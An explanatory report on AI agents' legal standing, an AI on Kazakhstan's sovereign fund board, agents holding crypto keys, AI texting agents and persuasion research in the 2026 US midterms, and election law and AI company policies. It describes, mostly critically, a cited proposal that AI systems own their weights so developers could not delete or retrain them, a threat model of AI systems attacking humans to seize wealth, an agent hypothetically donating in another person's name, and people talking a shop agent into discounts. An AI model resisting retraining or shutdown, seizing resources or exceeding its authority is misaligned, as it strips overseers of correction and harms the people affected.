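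Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems the rights to make contracts, own property and bring claims for harm. Humans and these systems could then trade repeatedly, and either side would lose the gains from future trade if it attacked. This would deter an attack only while those gains are large enough. If a system could expect $1 million a year from trade but had a 10% chance of seizing $1 billion, the prospect of losing that trade would do little to deter it.

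The same reasoning applies to smaller bargains. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish to offer AI systems such as Claude financial incentives in dealings about safety. Such offers require a way to follow through. With property rights, a system could hold the payment and sue for it if it wasn't paid. People could achieve part of this without giving the system legal personhood, for instance by putting money in a trust and requiring human trustees to spend it as the system chose.

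*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems should own their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the computers they need. The right would be inalienable, so a developer presumably couldn't delete or retrain a system that refused. That would remove one of the main remedies for a dangerous system. The paper also leaves open how to count agents that can copy themselves. If an agent with $1 million makes a thousand copies, courts or lawmakers would have to decide which of them owns the money.

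Hoel and Aguirre expect that granting AI systems almost any rights, including by allowing companies run only by machines, will lead to further rights until people lose power. They want every AI system to be registered and to have a natural person in control of it. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, argues that agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned a group of AI scientists that rights or legal personhood for AI systems could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic World News.

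The Pope's concern is strongest against the liability argument, because a register of responsible people would also give victims someone to sue, without creating a new legal person that could shield those people from liability. It doesn't address Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which is meant for systems that people may no longer be able to control.

### The AI system on Kazakhstan's sovereign fund board

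Delaware's existing corporation law requires every director to be a natural person, and UK law requires at least one human director on each board. Directors owe their company loyalty and care. If they breach those duties, a court can order them to pay damages or ban them from running companies, but either penalty would have little effect on software with no money or career. The AIC would avoid the requirement for human directors because, like many LLCs, it has no board.

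Kazakhstan is the most prominent exception, at least on paper. In September 2025 its government elected an AI system called SKAI to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the state fund that owns much of the country's energy and transport industry. The fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), called SKAI an independent member "with voting rights". SKAI analyses the fund's documents and board decisions since 2008. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, it took part in six of seven board meetings by the end of 2025.

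Ospanov (2025) points out in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that Kazakh company law allows only a natural person to be a director. Samruk-Kazyna, the fund, told a shareholders' association that a special law lets the government elect its board. That law covers who chooses the directors, but Ospanov finds nothing in it that changes who is eligible. The fund's own reports are also inconsistent. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI, the AI system, as one of eight members but not as one of the four independent directors.

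The board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by written ballot. SKAI can't sign a ballot, so a person presumably has to sign for it, but Kazakh law forbids directors to delegate their work.

SKAI's vote would matter most in a close decision, such as a bond issue on which the six human directors split three to three. If SKAI's vote settled it, a director on the losing side could ask a court to cancel the decision. A shareholder is among the few others who could, but the only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. Ospanov still advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in case a court strikes down a decision in which SKAI took part. The published records don't show how SKAI voted or whether its vote ever changed a result. The safest reading is that SKAI advises the board, which is step one of the scale, and that a court might not uphold its formal vote if someone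 challenged it.

Other companies have avoided the problem by giving AI systems no vote. Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company made its system, Aiden Insight, a board observer that follows discussions and offers analysis.

### What changes when software holds the keys

A bank decides whose orders to follow, but a cryptocurrency network accepts any valid transfer signed with a wallet's private key, a long secret number, without checking who or what signed it. A program can create a wallet in a moment without showing identification. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, saw early on that this would let software do business without a bank or an account in anyone's name.

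Suppose Ana puts $1,000 of cryptocurrency in a wallet, and her agent has the only copy of the key. The money is still legally hers, but she can't move it without the agent. If the agent pays a swindler, no bank can reverse the transfer. If she deletes the software without saving the key, nobody can spend the money. A court could order her or the company hosting the agent to hand over the key, but it couldn't order the network to return the money.

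Software rarely has this much control in practice. Whoever runs the server can usually copy the key or switch the program off. Ana could choose a wallet that requires both her signature and the agent's, or one that caps spending. The issuers of some stablecoins (tokens designed to keep a steady value, such as one dollar) can freeze them. To convert tokens into ordinary money, an agent will usually need an exchange, which has to check its customers' identities.

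ClawBank, a company that promotes "zero-human" businesses, says its agent Manfred formed its own LLC and can exchange more than 30 cryptocurrencies. Claw Times writes that the LLC belongs to the agent. That is doubtful, because a share in an LLC is property and software can't own property. Either the LLC has a person or organisation as its member, or it has no members and depends on Bayern's untested argument.

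If a court accepted that argument, a memberless company could legally own the money in a wallet while software held the only key. Someone the company had cheated could sue it and win, but there would be no owner who could make it pay.

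## How do election campaigns use AI agents, and do they change votes?

In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns let AI agents hold text conversations with voters. In most other cases, campaign staff used AI as a tool, including to make more than 200 advertisements. Experiments show that a short conversation with an AI model can shift people's stated opinions more than a campaign ad does. But much of the shift fades within weeks, few voters answer campaign texts, and there is no public evidence that texting agents changed the result of any race.

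### How a texting agent works

Democrat Ace Parsi's campaign for Congress in West Virginia used AI agents to text voters (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 30 October 2026). Parsi wanted voters to feel "seen and listened to", and an agent can talk with far more of them than his staff and volunteers could. He called it probably the most complicated decision of his campaign, as he describes himself as "personally pretty against AI" and has drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people don't support.

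Suppose Ana, the saver from earlier sections, lives in a district where a candidate uses such an agent. The campaign first gives the agent material it has approved. Convos, one of the companies selling the service, uses the candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points, according to Deseret News (2026). The agent also gets instructions on how to engage voters.

A Republican strategist told NPR in July that a person almost always writes and sends the first text (*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*). Convos recommends a one-sentence introduction and a question. Its co-founder, Andrew Missey, contrasted this with the usual "big block of information followed by a link" in an interview with Campaigns & Elections (*A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*).

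When Ana writes back that her electricity bill has doubled, the agent takes over. The model writes a reply based on her message, the instructions and the approved material, and the software texts it to her. Convos promises a reply within 30 seconds, in any language. The software also records that Ana cares about electricity prices, and the campaign can use this to shape later messages. She can text the number again any time until the campaign ends.

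People approve the source material and usually the opening text, but nobody in NPR's account approves the replies. Nobody realistically could, with thousands of conversations a day and a promised response time of 30 seconds. Staff can read the transcripts only after Ana has her answer. The agent is therefore at step three of the scale in the first section, and the campaign and the vendor set its limits.

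If the approved material doesn't cover electricity bills, a well-built agent would reply that it has no answer or pass the question to staff, but a badly built one might invent a policy. Nathan Rifkin, who helps run a texting company for progressive campaigns, told NPR that this risk outweighs the benefits. He also warned that people can lead chatbots to say "some pretty horrific things", which would then appear in the candidate's voice. Anthropic's employees needed no technical skill to talk the company's shop agent into discounts, and a campaign's opponents have a stronger motive to manipulate its agent.

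It is hard to know how many campaigns used these agents. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another vendor, told NPR that his clients prefer not to go public, partly because they don't know how voters will react. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and about 50 by July 2026, and hoped to pass 100 by the election. Experts told NPR that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats, so Parsi was not a typical user.

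### Ads, simulated voters and office work

People made the decisions in the campaigns' other main uses of AI. Dale Leal (2026) reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had counted more than 200 AI-generated ads by October. The project estimated that campaigns and outside groups had spent over $100 million on them, about 1% of the more than $10 billion spent on political ads.

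The best-known example of a campaign ad made with AI came from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the US Senate in Texas. The ad appeared to show his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, rewriting the Book of Genesis by hand. The voice and face seemed real, and a notice that AI had generated some of the video came up after 20 seconds. The words came from remarks Talarico had made, but the ad changed some of the wording and left out context, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). An ad like this can mislead voters as much as an agent can, but the campaign controls it differently, because it can watch the finished ad before releasing it and every viewer sees the same thing.

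By August, fully AI-generated ads had become more common, and Campaigns & Elections' *Election Briefing* (2026) reported that many media strategists expected the trend to speed up in the autumn. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that 20% of Republican consultants and 11% of Democratic consultants would consider it ethical to make an ad entirely with AI without telling the public. If the ad disclosed the use of AI, the figures rose to 68% and 56%. The article also mentions research by the consultants' own association suggesting that such ads might backfire with voters.

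Some Republican campaigns also poll simulated voters. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes a platform called Aaru that creates a pool of AI agents resembling an area's electorate. Staff can ask the agents about a candidate or test an ad on them, which is faster and cheaper than a real poll. These are agents in the technical sense, but they only advise the campaign and never contact voters.

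Using AI for office work is even more common. In its *2026 Member Survey* (2026), the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) asked members how AI had been most valuable to them. The share who named summarising or analysing large amounts of text rose from 24% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, while the share who named writing emails, texts or fundraising appeals fell from 26% to 20%.

Campaigns in other countries have used both agents and tools. In Tokyo's 2024 election for governor, the engineer Takahiro Anno used an AI avatar that composed its own answers to voters' questions about his policies. He came fifth. Before Pakistan's election the same year, while Imran Khan was in prison, his party chose the words for speeches and used an AI copy of his voice to deliver them.

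### What a conversation with AI does to opinions

The best evidence about elections comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. About 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles each chatted with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random. The conversations lasted about six minutes (Petrova, 2025, *AI can change political opinions*), and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

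The most quoted result is that the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters nearly four points towards her on a 100-point scale of preference. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. This table compares people whose AI argued for the named candidate with people whose AI argued for the opponent:

| Country | Candidate | Difference in the share who would vote for the candidate, in percentage points |
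|---|---|---|
| US | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| US | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These differences combine the effects of both AI models, so they overstate what one campaign could gain. In the US, comparing each person's answers before and after the chat shows gains of 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. The effects may have been smaller there because most Americans had already firmly made up their minds about Trump.

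The conversations also made some people more likely to say they would vote at all. In the US, each candidate's supporters rated their chance of voting about 2.5 points higher on a 100-point scale after talking with an AI that agreed with them. In Canada, the conversations had no clear effect on average. Many participants had already put their chance of voting at 100%, which left no room for an increase.

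*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, tested opinions on policies instead of candidates. It used 19 AI models to argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Across the conditions tested, the conversations moved ratings by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group.

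The researchers then looked at what made some conversations more persuasive. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. It had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to persuade. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one point. If that holds for campaigns, the records that texting agents build up on each voter may be more useful for choosing topics than for changing minds.

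Persuasive AI can also be inexpensive. The team trained a separate model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, a small open model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the predictor picked one. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, about the same as a version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

### Is AI more persuasive than ads and people?

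*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with real campaign material, testing seven models on two issues in two experiments with 19,145 people in total. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. A video of a human advocate raised support for this by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with AI raised it by an average of 20.3. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words, so some of the difference may come from the amount of argument people received.

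AI was also more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap.

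But the advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. The unrestricted models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the human debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. A campaign agent that sends short texts loses much of this advantage, but unlike a canvasser, it can hold a thousand conversations at once.

Researchers disagree about whether a conversation with a chatbot persuades people more than a single message does. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports on a study in which neither tailored messages nor long exchanges with a chatbot worked better than one basic argument. But in the 2025 UK experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The difference was only three to four points,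 which a smaller study like the one Petrova describes could miss. If that study is right, campaigns could get the same effect from an ordinary message, without an agent.

### More claims, more errors

The methods that made AI more persuasive in the UK experiments often made it less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' checkable claims were accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would produce 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate.

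When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, which suggests that false claims don't persuade better than true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues think the errors may be a by-product of packing in so many claims. If so, a campaign could avoid some errors by limiting its agent to approved facts, but the agent would be less persuasive. The Canadian experiment gives an idea of how much less. When the model arguing for Poilievre had to avoid facts and evidence altogether, its gain in votes for him fell from 7.2 points to 2.5.

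People don't reliably notice the errors. In the 2026 comparison with debaters and canvassers, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up. Inaccurate claims were also linked to people feeling they had learned a lot, as strongly as accurate claims were.

One side's AI may be less accurate than the other's. In the US election experiment, the model arguing for Trump made more inaccurate claims than the one arguing for Harris, according to the journal's peer-review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). A commentary quoted by Nature Asia adds that this can happen even when the model is told to be truthful. A campaign that asks its agent to be honest may therefore still send voters false statements that nobody has read beforehand.

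### Why a changed answer is not a changed vote

Most voters ignore campaign texts, unlike people in experiments, who are paid to pay attention. Santalucia told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. By July his company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. That is well below the response rate he gave, but both figures could be right if the company texted each person several times, or if many responses were just requests to stop.

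The people who do reply may also be hard to persuade. Some already support the candidate, and others reply because they follow politics closely and have firm views. Voters may also dislike talking to a machine. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* asked people in the US and the UK to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with had contacted them, through either a person or a chatbot. <br>

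*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports a penalty for using a chatbot, so a campaign that uses one could lose goodwill among the voters it hopes to win.

Much of the change in opinion also fades. About a third of the effect in the US election experiment remained after a month, as did 36% to 42% in the UK experiments. In the 2026 comparison, which had the longest follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers reached again five to ten months later. The effect of the debaters, canvassers and other human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Because the effect fades, a campaign would do best to start its conversations in the last few days before the election, but by then many people have already voted or made up their minds.

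A voter may hear from opposing campaigns' agents, but most experiments include only one side's. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a model persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. An opponent could therefore weaken a campaign's chatbot by accusing it of bias, an accusation that is easy to make because the campaign runs it.

Even a lasting change of opinion may not affect what someone does. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI can get people to sign petitions and donate money. But Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that AI's effects on actions can be unrelated to its effects on attitudes, and that conversations full of information do less to prompt action.

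Ordinary campaigning also has trouble changing votes. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact in US general elections. Their best estimate of its average effect on which candidate people chose was zero.

### From 100,000 texts to a handful of votes

To see roughly how much these losses matter, suppose a campaign sends 100,000 texts. The cautious column below uses Vector's rate of conversations per text and the before-and-after gain for Harris in the US experiment, and assumes that the conversations happen a month before the election. The generous column assumes that every text goes to a different person, that 10% of recipients have a full conversation, and that the effect matches the gain for Poilievre in Canada and doesn't fade. Both columns assume that 70% of the people who change their minds vote, and that the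 opponent doesn't respond.

| Step | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Conversations | 1,000 (1%) | 10,000 (10%) |
| People who switch to the candidate | 21 (2.1%) | 720 (7.2%) |
| Still persuaded on election day | 7 (a third) | 720 (all) |
| Votes gained | 5 (70%) | about 500 (70%) |

Each voter who switches from the opponent changes the margin by two votes, so the margin could move by up to 10 votes in the cautious case and 1,000 in the generous one. The closest race for the US House of Representatives in 2024 had a margin of 187 votes. The generous result would have decided that race, but it requires every assumption to favor the campaign.

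The cautious result may still be too high. It is based on the assumption that every text conversation has the same effect as a six-minute chat in an experiment, although most people who respond to Vector's texts send only a few messages. If only 15% of the conversations were long enough to have the full effect and the rest had none, the campaign would gain less than one vote.

Reminding supporters to vote could work better than persuasion, and it doesn't need an AI agent. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds* reports that campaign texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points. If the campaign sent each of its 100,000 texts to a different supporter and got the same effect, 250 more supporters would vote. That is 50 times the cautious estimate for persuasion.

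Cost comparisons are more favourable to AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) considered both whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it. The published version estimated that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*. But traditional methods were easier to scale up, and AI's lower cost per voter is of limited use if a campaign runs out of people willing to chat.

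Fundraising avoids some of these problems because a person can donate during the conversation, before the effect fades. In the 2026 comparison, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. The vendor Subtext says one political campaign sent nearly 71,000 texts with its AI service and received 115 donations, or about one for every 620 texts. Subtext doesn't say how many donations ordinary texts would have brought in.

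### When voters choose the subject

Voters also ask general chatbots about politics without any campaign involved. A company could secretly instruct its chatbot to favour one side, which would avoid the problem of unanswered texts. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this between August and October.

Researchers built a chatbot service and paid 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it, letting them choose what to talk about. For some voters, the chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

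Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have shifted support by one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

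Participants saw little of the hidden arguments. Four in ten in that group never saw the policy mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation topics to the service to encourage it. When the chatbot did mention the policy, it usually gave it only a sentence or two. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings to bring up the policy were no more persuaded than the rest, so more exposure didn't seem to help. Participants in the group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

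The participants knew they were in a study, and a company could probably make its model more persuasive by retraining it than by changing an instruction. An effect of one percentage point could also matter in a close election if it were real and reached millions of people. But people seldom discuss elections with chatbots. In the last week of September, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

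A chatbot that answers political questions can also inform people without changing their vote. In a study by Semra Sevi of the University of Toronto and her colleagues, people's knowledge of where parties stood on the issues they cared about improved by about 13 percentage points. Macdonald (2026) reports little effect on which party they preferred or intended to vote for.

### What the midterms can show

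A month after the election, no published study appears to have measured the texting agents' effect. The stealth experiment came out in late November, but it didn't involve campaign texts or a candidate. Vendors can count conversations and donations, but not how many people would have voted differently without the agent. The result in Parsi's district doesn't reveal the effect either, because he was running in a strongly Republican state and nobody knows how he would have done without the texts.

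A campaign could test an AI agent's effect by randomly dividing its phone list into three groups. One would get the AI agent, one an ordinary text and one nothing. US states keep public records of who voted, so the campaign could compare turnout in the three groups. The ballot is secret, so the campaign would have to survey people from each group after the election to measure persuasion. If the effects were as small as those in the cautious example, even a survey of thousands might not detect them.

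Researchers in Brazil planned a related trial for the country's October elections. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a test of whether short AI conversations on WhatsApp with people who distrust the electoral system reduce their belief in conspiracy theories and increase their trust in elections. The results will be evidence on whether AI can change minds on an everyday messaging app, but not on whether it can win votes for a candidate.

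## What stops an AI agent from campaigning, donating or standing for office?

Election law keeps AI agents off the ballot and treats any money they donate as coming from a person or an organisation. It does much less to limit what they write to voters. No US federal law deals specifically with AI in campaigning, and the EU has postponed its strictest rules to December 2027. AI companies have their own policies, but every AI tool that researchers tested before the midterms produced convincing fake evidence of election fraud.

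### The people behind two AI candidates

In 2024 Victor Miller, a librarian in Cheyenne, Wyoming, applied to run for mayor and promised to let a chatbot called VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen) make the decisions. He described himself as its "meat avatar" and, on the application form, gave "Vic" as the name to appear on the ballot. Cowboy State Daily's *Cheyenne City Clerk Says Artificial Intelligence Candidate For Mayor Is OK* (2024) reports that the city clerk thought she had no authority to interfere with his choice. Wyoming's Secretary of State, Chuck Gray, objected to the use of the bot's name.

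In *Statement on Laramie County ballot and Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (2024), county clerk Debra Lee ruled that the candidate was Miller, not the AI VIC. Wyoming allows only qualified voters to run, and VIC was not a registered voter. Miller's name appeared on the ballot, and he came fourth of six with 327 of the 11,036 votes, according to GZERO Media's *The AI who lost an election*.

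That same summer the businessman Steve Endacott ran for the British Parliament in Brighton Pavilion as AI Steve, an avatar that could hold up to 10,000 conversations at once. ITV's *'AI Steve' stands as MP candidate for Brighton Pavilion* (2024) describes his plan to let the avatar talk to constituents and create policies while he attended Parliament in person. UK Parliament's official result, *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024*, lists the candidate as "AI, Steve", with 179 votes, or 0.3%. The UK's election watchdog had already explained that Endacott would become the MP if AI Steve won, NDTV reported. British candidates may appear on the ballot under a name they commonly use, so using the avatar's name did not change who was legally standing.

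If either man had won, he could have ignored his AI system's advice, because campaign promises don't legally bind elected officials. The system would have been at step one or two of the scale in the first section, since he would still have had to cast every vote and sign every document. But no general rule stops a mayor from doing whatever a chatbot recommends. The ban on AI candidates gives voters a person they can remove from office, but that person may still leave the decisions to an AI system.

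Miller has since tried to use that gap. KGAB, a Cheyenne radio station, reports that he announced his 19-year-old nephew Landon, who "doesn't care about politics", would run for the city council in 2026 and hand the seat over to VIC. City council members must be registered voters too, so Landon could follow VIC's advice but could not transfer the seat.

The same division applies to voting. Ana, the saver from earlier sections, can ask an agent whom to vote for and copy its answer onto her ballot. But if the agent fills in and returns a ballot in someone else's name, whoever set it up to do that has committed fraud.

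### Whose donation is it?

US federal law defines a contribution as something of value that a "person" gives to influence a federal election. A person can be a human being or an organisation, but not software. If Ana tells her agent to give a candidate $100 using her bank card, the donation is hers and counts towards her limit. For 2025–26, that limit is $3,500 per candidate per election. Foreigners who are barred from donating are also barred from doing so through an agent.

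Now suppose Ana sets aside $5,000 and asks the agent to support candidates who would lower electricity bills. The agent sends $4,000 to one of them for the general election. The money is still hers, so she has probably exceeded the limit by $500, although she chose neither the candidate nor the amount. The campaign must check the donations it receives and would normally refund the excess.

The agent might instead give the last $500 in Ana's brother's name to stay under the limit. US law bans giving in another person's name. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance rules, could probably seek a civil penalty from Ana even if she didn't know what the agent had done. A criminal conviction requires a knowing and wilful violation, which prosecutors would struggle to prove if the agent had devised the scheme by itself.

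The law is less clear when an agent fills in a donation form. These forms usually ask donors to confirm that they are eligible and are using their own money. If an agent ticks those boxes, no person has made the confirmation, and no FEC rule specifically covers that. An agent's work can also count as a donation. Volunteers' unpaid time is not a contribution, but that exemption doesn't cover software, and a company that lent a candidate its agent for free would probably be making an illegal corporate contribution.

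The FEC generally attributes a donation from a limited liability company with one human owner to that owner. If a company had no members, as in Bayern's untested scheme, the FEC would have nobody to attribute the donation to. A careful campaign would refuse the money, because the company couldn't show that it was eligible to give.

The FEC also needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty. It lost that quorum in spring 2025 and still lacked one at the start of 2026, so a donor who broke the rules then had less reason to fear enforcement.

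### Why an agent may text but not call

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone services, ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on automated calls. A campaign therefore needs a person's consent before using such a voice to call their mobile phone. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, so 10,000 calls could cost the campaign $5 million.

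The voice ruling doesn't cover texts. The 1991 law restricts texts sent with an autodialer, but in 2021 the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Campaigns mostly get numbers from voter lists, so they can usually text without consent. An agent like the one Ace Parsi's campaign used in West Virginia could text Ana about her electricity bill, but it would need her permission to call her with the same message in a synthetic voice.

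Mobile phone companies also require campaigns to register before sending bulk texts, and can block those that don't. Registration ties the agent's messages to an identifiable organisation, but it doesn't involve checking whether each reply is true.

More than half of US states have laws on AI-generated deepfakes in elections, and most of these require a label on realistic fakes of candidates. Legislators wrote them mainly for ads, so they usually wouldn't cover a truthful text conversation with an agent that doesn't disclose that it is AI. California's 2019 bot law is more relevant because it bans using a bot to influence someone's vote while deliberately misleading them about whether it is artificial. But it applies only to bots on public websites and apps, and a court might decide that private text messages are neither.

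Courts have also limited what states can do. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one because it violated the right to free speech and the other because it conflicted with a federal law that protects online platforms. According to The Next Web (2026), political groups funded by AI companies and their investors are spending heavily to get a national framework that would override state laws.

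Dale Leal reports that the use of AI in politics remains unregulated at the federal level. The FEC considered writing a rule on AI in campaign ads but decided against it in September 2024, explaining that the existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate's campaign applies whatever technology someone uses. The ban covers an agent that sends texts posing as an opponent's campaign, but not one that openly works for its own candidate and gets the facts wrong.

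### The EU's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as "high-risk" if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. High-risk systems are legal but come with extra duties. This election category excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that plans a candidate's travel.

A company that sold a vote-seeking text agent in Poland would therefore have to assess and reduce the agent's risks, test its accuracy, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it and step in. The company would also have to register the agent in an EU database before selling it. The campaign that used the agent would have to assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. A company that broke these rules could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever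 is higher.

An agent could probably stay at step three, replying by itself, if staff could monitor it and switch it off, because human oversight under the Act doesn't require a person to approve every message.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because it happens to change a voter's mind. But a campaign that adapts one to win votes can take on the duties of the system's provider, because it has changed the system's purpose.

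The EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, too late for France's presidential election in April 2027 and Poland's parliamentary election that autumn. Systems already on the market by the new date will be exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to launch early. Since August 2026, the Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious.

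Separate EU rules on political advertising have applied since October 2025. Political ads must carry a label naming who paid for them and the election they concern. Campaigns may use personal data to target people online only with their explicit consent, and may not profile them using sensitive data such as political opinions or religion. In the three months before a vote, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy ads about it. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply with the rules. The definition of political advertising covers messages sent by any means, so it probably includes those an agent writes for a party. An agent that remembers a voter's views and adjusts its next message to them would be hard to reconcile with the limits on profiling.

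Brazil's electoral law goes further and bars chatbots from recommending candidates, which restricts even step one of the scale, where the system only advises. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026) summarises a study by the campaign group Ekō, which found that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all broke this rule before the October elections.

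### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allow

An AI company can refuse uses that the law permits. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bans "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, but allows work directed by people, such as planning, translation and everyday writing. OpenAI's general rules appear stricter because they prohibit all political campaigning, but its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as creating or distributing scaled messaging of this kind.

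Anthropic has loosened its rules on political uses of Claude. In 2024, it prohibited any use of Claude to promote a candidate or solicit votes or donations (Anthropic, 2024). A revision effective September 2025 narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) treats creating campaign content as a legitimate request that Claude should fulfil.

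Google has published less about its models. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) found that Google's elections page relied on rules for search, advertising and YouTube and didn't discuss how Google prevents people from making deceptive content with Gemini. Google's generative AI policy does forbid deliberately misleading claims about democratic processes.

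| Company | Mass messages for a candidate | Other campaign work | Voting information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned | Allowed if people direct it | Data from the nonprofit Democracy Works and the Associated Press |
| Anthropic | No blanket ban, but deception and voter targeting are banned | Allowed | A banner linking to Democracy Works' TurboVote |
| Google | No specific rule on its elections page | No specific rule on its elections page | Links to official sources |

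A vendor that ran a texting agent on OpenAI's models would probably break OpenAI's rules, even if the messages were honest. If the agent ran on Claude, whether it broke the rules would depend on whether it targeted voters, and choosing its arguments from a stored profile of Ana might well count as targeting. Bernard found that xAI, which makes Grok, had no clear election policy.

Companies can also abandon voluntary commitments. Before the 2024 elections, many signed an agreement in Munich to combat deceptive AI content. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, said that the agreement's website seemed to have disappeared and that he had seen no recent reports on the companies' progress.

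### Do the safeguards work?

Anthropic tested its models with 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations that imitated the steps of a manipulation campaign, Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%. People who run such campaigns can try again after a refusal, so they could still get some help from a model that fails 6% or 10% of the time.

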